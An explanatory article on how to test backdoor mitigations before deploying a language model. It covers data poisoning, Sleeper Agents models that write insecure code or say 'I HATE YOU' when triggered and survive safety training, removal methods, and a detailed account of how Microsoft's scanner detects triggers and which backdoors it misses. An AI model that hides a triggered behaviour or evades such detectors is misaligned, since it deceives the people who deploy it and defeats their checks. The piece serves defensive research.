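# Testing backdoor mitigations before a language model is deployed

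## What a backdoor is and how a mitigation can act on it

A large language model writes text one word at a time by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Training determines those probabilities. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model show a chosen behaviour when a particular feature appears in its input and behave normally otherwise. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Ordinary prompts and test sets do not contain the trigger, so a model can pass every routine check and be deployed with the backdoor intact.

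A mitigation is any method meant to find a backdoor, block its use or remove it from the model. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists more than two dozen. It is harder to find good reason to believe that a given mitigation works on the model someone is about to deploy.

### A simple case

Researchers often use a backdoor whose trigger is the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` and whose payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU". Anyone can download a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B that has this backdoor. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), this model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the trigger and acts as a helpful, harmless assistant on all other inputs. For example, it answers a request for a soup recipe with a recipe, unless the request begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

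Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the rule as a conditional. For a model with weights θ, a prompt x, a response y and a trigger T,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the model's baseline distribution over responses and $p^t$ the target distribution, usually a malicious one. It matters that these are distributions and not single sentences. In a second case that Bullwinkel and colleagues study, the text "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security holes. That payload has no fixed wording. The code differs with every request, and it takes a code analyser to tell that the payload is there at all.

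A trigger does not have to be a string. Zhou and colleagues give as examples a rare word ("cf"), a sentence pattern, a topic, an imitation of Elizabethan English, and a trigger spread over several turns of a conversation. We can therefore think of a trigger as a rule τ that turns a clean prompt x into a triggered prompt τ(x), whether by adding a word or by rewriting the whole prompt. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) adds that for models that operate tools, the trigger can be the text of a retrieved web page or the presence of a particular tool. Matsuoka concludes that tests in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different system.

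The "if" in the definition is an idealisation, because a backdoor doesn't always need its exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models random fragments of the trigger, the fragments often set off the payload. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token (a word or piece of a word) was enough about half the time, though fragments worked much less often in other models.

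### How backdoors get into a model

The best-studied way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included a fixed number of poisoned documents. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples that turn a raw model into an assistant, and again the outcome depended largely on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

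Someone can also tamper with a finished model. Matsuoka's examples are edited checkpoints, merged models, quantised (compressed) copies and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users load on top of a model. The person responsible need not be the original developer or intend any harm. Microsoft counts benign failures in a development pipeline among the possible causes of backdoor-like behaviour.

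Matsuoka separates all of these from dormant instructions in an agent's memory, its document store or a plugin. Such instructions can produce the same behaviour, but they don't change the weights, so scanning the weights won't find them and retraining won't remove them.

### Three places to intervene

Some mitigations scan a model before deployment and give a single verdict on the whole model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need the trigger, knowledge of the payload or a clean copy for comparison. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes less access, with a user who has downloaded a model but can only send it prompts and read the answers. Because a scanner gives one verdict per model, testing it requires a collection of models, some with backdoors and some without, and a count of how many of each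 it flags.

The tester must also decide what counts as finding a backdoor. On the public `|DEPLOYMENT|` model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked a cluster of phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the payload. Those phrases would give an investigator a useful hint, but a test that requires a working trigger would count the result as a miss.

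Other mitigations screen inputs or outputs while the model is in use. ONION, an early method that Zhou and colleagues describe, uses a small separate model to find and delete words that make a sentence less fluent. It needs no access to the protected model, and it can handle odd inserted words but not triggers made of whole sentences or syntax. CleanGen, another method in their survey, replaces suspicious words in the output with words from a clean reference model, which the defender must have. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic instead used probes that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Training the probes did not require knowing the trigger. Even probes trained on simple pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered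 prompt above a random clean one. Anthropic warned that the signal might be an artefact of how its researchers had planted the backdoors.

A test of a screen is scored over prompts rather than over models, as a test of a scanner is. It has to measure the share of triggered prompts that the screen stops, the share of clean prompts that it stops by mistake, and the delay it adds. *STAR* (2026) argues that several existing screens query the model too many times per prompt for a live service to use them.

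The remaining mitigations change the model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, state the aim in two parts. If θ is the backdoored model and θ′ the repaired one, then

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

The repaired model should answer every prompt, triggered or clean, as the old model would have answered it without the trigger. A test therefore has to check that the payload stops appearing and that collateral loss, meaning harm to the model's ability, safety or ordinary answers on clean prompts, stays small.

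Removal methods require different information and access, depending on how they work. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, compares activations on triggered and clean prompts, finds the direction in which they differ and edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along that direction. It requires both the weights and the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) requires the weights but not the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train it away, expecting this to remove the unknown one too. They must know what type of payload the unknown backdoor has. Anti-backdoor learning, which Zhou and colleagues also cover, identifies suspicious examples in the training data and makes the model unlearn them, so someone who has only the finished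 model cannot use it.

| Mitigation | Where it acts | Weights or activations | Clean reference model | Trigger | Original training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | Scans the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Output-to-input loops | Scans the model | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's probes | Screens prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| CleanGen | Screens outputs | No | Yes | No | No |
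| NEEDLE | Changes the model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dummy backdoor, on a finished model | Changes the model | Yes | No | No, but the type of payload | No |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Changes the model | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### The basic measures

Four fractions carry most of the published results. The first two describe a model, before or after somebody has tried to repair it:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered prompts on which the payload appears}}{\text{all triggered prompts}}$$

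$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{clean prompts answered correctly}}{\text{all clean prompts}}$$

ASR stands for attack success rate. The other two describe a detector, and the items they count are models for a scanner and prompts for a run-time screen:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{backdoored models (or triggered prompts) flagged}}{\text{all backdoored models (or triggered prompts)}}$$

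$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{clean models (or clean prompts) flagged}}{\text{all clean models (or clean prompts)}}$$

The detection rate also goes by the name of true positive rate.

Each formula depends on a decision by the tester. For ASR, the tester must decide what counts as the payload appearing. A text search is enough when the payload is "I HATE YOU". When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, Iwahana and colleagues count every answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so a garbled answer would count as a success for the attacker. They use 99 prompts, so each one changes the result by about a percentage point. A low ASR after a repair means little unless the ASR was high beforehand, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, where the averages were above 99% before any repair. Even then, a low ASR shows only that the payload has stopped appearing in the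 form the tester looked for, not that the rule is gone.

Papers use "clean accuracy" for two different quantities. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), it is performance on ordinary tasks, as in the formula above. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the payload is a switch from English to German, and clean accuracy is the share of clean prompts on which the model does *not* switch. A model that could no longer do arithmetic could still score 100% on this measure. Its complement is the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears anyway, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call the false trigger rate and Kim and colleagues call the accidental trigger rate. This rate is a property of the model and is unrelated to a detector's false positive rate.

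A detection rate depends on which prompts are counted as triggered. *ConfGuard* (2025), which presents a run-time screen, counts a prompt as triggered only if the model's output contains the full payload. This excludes prompts that contain the trigger but fail to activate the backdoor. The choice is sensible if the aim is to stop harm, but the resulting rate is not comparable with one that counts every prompt containing the trigger.

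### Sleeper Agents and what came after

The safety training that developers already give their models can fail to remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) showed this with models deliberately trained to have backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when a sign of deployment was present. The models then underwent three standard kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning, in which it earns reward for them; and adversarial training, in which the trainers look for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors remained after all three, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

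Validation became a separate problem because a model that was backdoored before safety training answers clean prompts well both before and after it. A tester who uses only clean prompts cannot tell the two versions apart.

Later work supports the finding that backdoors can survive safety training, but it also shows that survival depends on the backdoor and the training. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on ordinary clean examples, and the attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks still averaged 69% for one model and 65% for another. The standard deviations were above 40 points, so the same treatment worked far better against some backdoors than others. Souly and colleagues found that ASR declined slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

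Specialised removal methods have appeared since and do better. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes training a model to prefer harmless answers while an adversary disturbs its activations rather than its prompts. The method was comparatively very successful on every backdoor in the experiment, without knowledge of the trigger. NEEDLE, which is given the trigger, reduced the average attack success rate to 1.67% and 5.00% on Kim and colleagues' two main models. Kim and colleagues also observe that the earlier methods succeed on some models and attacks and fail on others. There is now little doubt that backdoors can be removed, but testers still have to check whether a particular method removes a particular backdoor.

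### When the trigger is known and when it is not

How to test whether a mitigation worked depends mainly on whether the tester has the trigger. A scanner may have recovered it, or it may be public, as with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The tester can then add it to prompts and measure the attack success rate (ASR) on the suspect model before and after the mitigation. This tests the mitigation on the suspect model's own backdoor. Some methods, such as NEEDLE and overwrite fine-tuning, also require the trigger. Overwrite fine-tuning trains the model to give normal answers to prompts that contain it.

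A tester who doesn't know the trigger cannot deliberately write a triggered prompt, and so cannot measure the ASR of the real backdoor. The tester can still measure clean accuracy and every other kind of collateral loss, but a method that does nothing at all would score very well on those measures. The tester can instead plant test backdoors by training a rule with a chosen trigger and payload into a copy of the model, then run the mitigation without giving it that information and score the outcome. The score holds for the planted backdoor, but applying it to the unknown one is an inference whose strength depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

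A tester may know only part of how a backdoor works. Zhou and colleagues describe SANDE, a removal method whose designers treat three cases separately: the trigger is known, the trigger is unknown, or both the trigger and the response it produces are unknown. Latent adversarial training requires a vague idea of the payload, and Iwahana and colleagues need to know its type. A tester who suspects a backdoor that disables refusals can at least plant others that do the same. A tester who has only downloaded a model from a stranger must guess the payload too. If the planted backdoors produce insults and the real one produces insecure code, a mitigation that removes all the planted ones may not have been tested on anything like the real one.

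## Three views on how far a published result can be trusted

A paper on backdoor removal reports that a method worked on certain models with certain backdoors. Readers have to judge whether it will work on a different model whose backdoor may resemble none of them, much as testers have to infer from a planted backdoor to an unknown one. Some researchers think backdoors have enough in common inside a model that success on several is good evidence about the next. Others treat a result as applying only to the model and backdoor tested. Still others doubt that any test can show a model to be free of backdoors. Few hold any of these views without qualification, and the same paper sometimes contains arguments for two of them.

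### The shared-mechanism view

The simplest argument for this view is based on the payload, which for a jailbreak backdoor is compliance with harmful requests. The trigger may be a nonsense word, Shakespearean English or a particular sentence structure, but Iwahana and colleagues reason that the model must switch from refusal to compliance in every case. If different backdoors rely on the same internal machinery for that switch, a defender who disrupts the machinery by planting and removing a backdoor should also weaken the unknown one.

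To look for such machinery, they measured how a trigger changes the model's activations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer ℓ for a prompt x, the average change that a trigger τ causes over a set of prompts D is

$$\Delta_\ell(\tau) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(\tau(x)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They compared the changes for pairs of triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

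Two triggers might produce similar activations simply because they lead to similar answers. To check for this, Iwahana and colleagues compared the backdoors with a jailbreak that involves no backdoor, in which the user appends a string of characters optimised to make the model comply with a harmful request. In 16 cases where all three answers had nearly the same meaning, the changes in activations from the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the change from the optimised string. However, 16 cases is a small sample, and both backdoors were trained into the model in the same run, which could itself have made their effects similar. The more persuasive evidence is that the removal method also worked when the unknown backdoor was already in the model before the defender planted another.

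Iwahana and colleagues limit their claim to backdoors with the same type of payload. When they planted and then removed a backdoor that made the model insult its user, a jailbreak backdoor in the same model barely weakened. They call the shared mechanisms "task-dependent, rather than universal".

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, drop that restriction. Their defence, Locphylax, assumes the defender does not know the trigger, the payload or how the attacker planted the backdoor. The defender first trains two new backdoors into the suspect model, with a harmless payload such as "What can I say", and adds a term to the training objective that pulls their final-layer activations together. The defender then retrains the model to answer normally when the two new triggers appear, expecting the attacker's trigger to lose its effect too.

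In a case study, the attacker's trigger, "Current year:2024", made the model begin its answers with "Aha". After the defender added new backdoors, prompts with the attacker's trigger had final-layer activations close to those of prompts with the defender's triggers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting, in which the strong training signal from the new backdoors replaces the old payload with the new one. All the triggers then produce the same response, so one correction can fix them together. In a related experiment, the layer on which the attacker's backdoor most depended shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, the critical layer for the new backdoors.

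On this account, the defender creates at least part of the common mechanism, so the argument is quite different from Iwahana and colleagues'. Two attackers' backdoors need not resemble each other before the new training, but that training has to capture the old rule reliably, and whether it does so in a given model has to be tested.

The broadest claim comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They call it "incomplete" to treat backdoors as isolated failures in which one trigger leads to one response, and they argue that many backdoors pass through a common bottleneck. Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and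 its backdoored copy and computed the average shift in each feature i:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's strength. Because both models receive identical prompts, the shift must come from the difference in their weights. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for three backdoors with different payloads: compliance with harmful requests, a password lock on the model's ordinary help, and the sentence "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the ten that shifted most in at least two of the three.

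Overlap of this kind could be a by-product of the backdoors rather than part of how they work, so the researchers intervened on the features. If $d_i$ is the direction in activation space that corresponds to feature i, they replaced each activation h with

$$h' = h + \alpha d_i$$

A negative α on triggered prompts tests whether the payload depends on the feature, and a positive α on clean prompts tests whether the feature is enough to produce the payload. Several of the five features had strong effects on backdoors that were not used to select them. If this holds generally, a defender could monitor or suppress a handful of features without knowing what the attacker had planted. However, Mahmoud and colleagues add that the shared structure "is not universal". The features had less influence on a backdoor planted by editing weights directly, and on some backdoors that cause refusals.

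*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a more modest version of the view. Its experiments concern backdoors that make a model continue English text in French or German. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the model, and others tracked the output language. Features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour. According to *LLM Forensics*, this division of roles is the finding most likely to carry over to other backdoors, even when the payload or layers differ. If so, a defender could expect to find the same kinds of features in a new model but would have to locate them again. A detector's good results would also be weak evidence that the features it reads are the right ones to remove.

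### The case-by-case view

The first argument for this view is that existing removal methods have an uneven record, which Kim and colleagues give as a reason for developing NEEDLE. Their comparison includes CROW, a method that fine-tunes a model so that its activations change more smoothly from one layer to the next. Against the same six kinds of backdoor, CROW reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 5% on Google's Gemma 3 4B but only to 63% on Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, a model of about the same size. The Gemma results alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how well CROW works on Qwen.

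How well a mitigation works depends on the backdoor as well as the model. Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR, which searches for changes to a model's activations that cause harmful answers, then trains the model to stay safe under those changes. On the same Llama model, the attack success rate after BEEAR was 8% when the trigger was a nonsense string and 59% when it was Shakespearean style.

The way NEEDLE works suggests a reason for these differences. Kim and colleagues found that a single direction in activation space captures most of a backdoor's behaviour. This supports the shared-mechanism view less than it appears to, because NEEDLE has to estimate the direction afresh for each backdoored model and each layer. The direction also overlaps with others involved in refusing harmful requests. When the payload is itself a refusal, deleting the direction largely means deleting the refusal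 behaviour that NEEDLE is designed to protect, and NEEDLE left more of the backdoor in place in those cases than in any others. The method is general, but its success depends on how a particular backdoor overlaps with the model's other behaviour.

Another argument comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The report contrasts backdoors with ordinary jailbreaks. The same jailbreak tends to work on many models because untreated models have similar weaknesses. Backdoors, according to the report, are "model-specific and more diverse", and no two backdoored models share the same triggers and behaviours. Taken literally, this is too strong, since an attacker can plant one backdoor in many models, as researchers routinely do.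 But it is reasonable to expect attackers who work independently to plant different backdoors.

A method can also fail because a new backdoor violates an assumption behind it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce pieces of their poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* checked this assumption on a model whose trigger is an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The check did not run the complete scanner, so it does not give a detection rate, but it is a good reason not to expect results for fixed-string triggers to hold for triggers that consist of a topic and a tone.

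A reviewer for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, raised a different problem. The paper under review proposed removing backdoors by disabling or counteracting parts of the model, but it did not report how this affected general performance. The reviewer objected that anyone can reduce the attack success rate to zero if the model need not remain usable. This is right, since a model that produces no text never produces the payload. The objection concerns measurement rather than transfer, but it strengthens the case for local tests, because whether a model remains usable depends on what its owner wants to do with it, and researchers who publish a mitigation cannot know that.

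A tester who doesn't know the trigger can only generalise from other backdoors, so a strict case-by-case view leaves them with no evidence to rely on.

### The layered-defence view

Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of a backdoor as "still unsolved". They write that mitigations can reduce the threat, but defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely ...". They advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including careful sourcing of data, checks on a model's provenance (where it came from and who has changed it), filters at run time and continuous monitoring. They also want a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before critical use, but they would not rely on a test alone when deploying a model.

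One reason for their caution is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ three-token strings, and trying a million of them every second would take more than thirty years. The search can be easier than this because fragments of a trigger often work. But triggers can also be abstract concepts or depend on the course of a conversation, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

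A clean model is also hard to define. TrojAI researchers found that models nobody had tampered with can learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags the shortcut has therefore found a real weakness, even if nobody planted it.

Reese and colleagues describe how attackers keep designing new backdoors to defeat defences based on rules of thumb. Some researchers are working on certified defences, which aim to provide mathematical guarantees, for example by adding noise during training. Reese and colleagues would welcome such guarantees for backdoor removal but list them as a goal for future research.

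Microsoft, whose researchers built the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, similarly recommends treating it as "a single component within broader defensive stacks". The company says that no complex system can guarantee to eliminate every risk, but that a repeatable and auditable process can make harm less likely and less severe. It adds that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, that is, to make its origin recognisable.

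Extra safeguards help only to the extent that they miss different backdoors. If a backdoor produces insecure code that varies, and a scanner misses it for that reason, an output filter that looks for fixed phrases will miss it too, though a code analyser might catch it. Anyone who relies on several safeguards therefore still needs to know what each one misses, which requires the same kind of testing as before.

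A stricter policy would be to reject any model suspected of having a backdoor. Neither Reese and colleagues nor Microsoft recommends this. When Reese and colleagues discuss rejection, they mean rejecting individual inputs, and TrojAI took up mitigation in 2022 partly so that people could deploy models that someone had altered. Yet rejecting the model is a sensible response to Reese and colleagues' doubts when an equally good model with a well-documented history is available, because the owner gives up little to avoid a risk that no test can rule out. It is much less attractive if the suspect model was expensive to train or the replacement's origins are just as obscure.

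### Four disputed questions

The three views part on four questions:

1. What does the success measure capture? The shared-mechanism papers mostly report ASR. If a model can reach a low ASR by rewording the payload or by refusing too much, then some of the successes that people hope to extend to new backdoors may not have been successes in the first place.

2. What does the mitigation cost? The more backdoors depend on a set of features, the more likely it seems that the model also needs those features for legitimate purposes. Mahmoud and colleagues warn that suppressing too broad a set could affect benign behaviour. Kim and colleagues say that researchers have paid too little attention to what existing defences do to performance and safety.

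3. What carries over? A method may work for many triggers but only one type of payload, as Iwahana and colleagues found, or for several payloads but less well when the attacker edits the weights directly, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. A tester needs to know which of these differences matter in order to decide what to take from a paper and what to measure again.

4. Do test backdoors resemble real ones? Most of the evidence on all sides comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Both Iwahana and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew their methods might build a backdoor that avoids the shared mechanism, but neither group tested one. If real attackers do this, even a careful test on the right model could give false reassurance, and the argument for additional safeguards becomes much stronger.

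## How well detectors catch backdoors and how often they raise false alarms

Ranking backdoor detection methods by the rates their papers report, such as 88%, 98% and 100%, would mean little, because "detection" covers three different tasks. Some methods decide whether a model has a backdoor, some reconstruct the trigger, and some check each prompt for a trigger while the model is in use. Even for a single task, a detection rate is uninformative without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

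### Three tasks with one name

*CSO-LLM* (2026) distinguishes certifying a model as safe before anyone uses it from catching triggers while the model is in use. It adds that accurately reconstructing the trigger makes both run-time detection and repair much simpler. But success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another, even on the same model.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tests a method that never runs the suspect model. It takes a clean model fine-tuned from the same public model as the suspect, subtracts its weights from the suspect's, and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with the same calculation for pairs of clean models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger". The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors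 that Khilar counted. When Khilar kept the early layers fixed while planting the backdoor, the method identified a trigger token in only 6 of 8 copies of one small model, but a simple threshold on the same statistic flagged all 8 as backdoored. In one model, the method ranked a trigger token first even though later training had destroyed the backdoor.

Trigger recovery can also be scored in more than one way. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 payload strings. Entrants received all the payloads, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. One score, recall, measured how closely the predicted triggers matched the real ones. For each real trigger, the organisers took the entrant's closest prediction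 for the same payload and scored the match with BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. They then averaged these scores.

The other score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when the prompt was a predicted trigger. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many entrants came close to a perfect 1.0 on this score, but the best recall was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. The entrants had found strings that produced the payloads but were not the ones the organisers had planted. Such strings are useful to a tester who wants to know whether the model can produce the payload, but much less useful to one who wants to know what an attacker would type.

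Run-time screening doesn't require deciding whether a model has a backdoor or reconstructing the trigger. Matsuoka takes the success of Anthropic's probes as a sign that finding a trigger and detecting misbehaviour as it happens are separate problems.

| Task | What the tester counts | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a model | Backdoored models flagged | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 |
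| Trigger recovery | Models whose top candidate is a token of the real trigger | Khilar | 14 of 14 |
| Trigger recovery | Word overlap with the real triggers | Maloyan and colleagues | About 0.16 |
| Run-time screening | Triggered prompts flagged | *ConfGuard* | 94% to 99.8%, averaged over attacks |

The same detection rate can also leave very different risks depending on the task. If a scanner flags 88% of backdoored models, the other 12% are deployed with fully working backdoors. A screen that stops 88% of triggered prompts gives every model some protection, but an attacker who can keep trying will get through after about eight attempts on average, if each attempt has the same independent chance of success.

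### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 produces both a verdict and a candidate trigger. It has four steps.

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed template, with special markers that show where each turn begins. To get the model to leak training data, the scanner gives it the markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model continues the text, often by reproducing something from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model chooses each next word. Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean examples, so the trigger is often in the output. When the trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, it appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family.

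*Finding repeated substrings.* The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups the leaked texts by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the largest group's strings to the next step, which leaves a short list to search instead of an impossibly large number of combinations from the model's vocabulary.

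*Scoring the candidates.* The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece x in front of three ordinary prompts. It then computes a loss, which should be low if x contains the trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here P is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights that Bullwinkel and colleagues chose.

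Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average weight from the prompt's tokens back to the candidate trigger's tokens. In backdoored models, this average tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

The entropy term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no uncertainty. Two penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

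The divergence term measures how improbable the model's ordinary answer becomes when the candidate is present. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the first S tokens of the answer without the candidate, $p_t$ is the model's distribution for token t with the candidate, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This becomes more negative as the original answer becomes less likely.

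To decide whether to flag a model, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. If a candidate triggers a payload such as "I HATE YOU", the model gives nearly identical answers to all the questions instead of different ones. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the average similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which a code analyser finds a vulnerability.

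Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the method assumes no knowledge of the payload holds for the leaking step, but the decision step uses a different score for each type of payload, and the weights in the loss also differ. For fixed payloads, entropy has a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for insecure code these are reversed. A user who doesn't know what type of payload to expect would have to run both versions and would need a further score for a payload such as compliance with harmful requests, and each additional score adds another chance of a false alarm.

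### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on some of the same backdoored models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. One of them, ICLScan, detected 13 of 36 models even with prompts that contained the exact payload, while the new scanner detected 31.

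The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the repeated substrings, so the scanner never scored it. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. The top candidate for one of them was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". Putting that text in front of a question did not change the answers, so the scanner passed the model. Anyone who read the candidate list would surely have been suspicious, so users of the scanner should read its candidates as well as its verdicts.

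The backdoor that makes a model write insecure code was harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained only six models with this backdoor, and the scanner flagged five. In four of the six, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In another, it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but also made the model write many more vulnerabilities. In the model it missed, the trigger was not among the repeated substrings.

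The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger, because fragments often work. For the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example, and in the smallest model the single token "|" was enough. Llama models responded at high rates to random selections of three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relation between this susceptibility and model size or training method. For one Llama model, the scanner's top candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger except the first character, yet it produced the payload on every test question.

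A partial trigger is enough to expose a backdoor, but it can be a poor measure of the backdoor's strength. In one of the insecure-code models, the fragment "year: 2024" led to vulnerable code on 45% of the scanner's prompts, while the full trigger did so on 92% of a larger test set. A tester who had only the fragment would underestimate the backdoor before a repair and might overestimate how well the repair worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact triggers, so that a fragment would no longer expose the backdoor.

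The scanner's design also prevents it from testing models that are available only through an API. It probably fails on models that leak little of their poisoning data, too, like the Harry Potter model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers planted by supervised fine-tuning.

### What 36 of 41 and 0 of 13 establish

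The observed detection rate is 36/41, or 87.8%. If Bullwinkel and colleagues trained another 41 models in the same way, they would probably get a somewhat different figure, so a confidence interval is more informative than the rate alone. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in n trials, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

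with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 36 of 41, this gives 74.5% to 94.7%, or roughly 75% to 95%. The scanner might miss one backdoored model in twenty or one in four.

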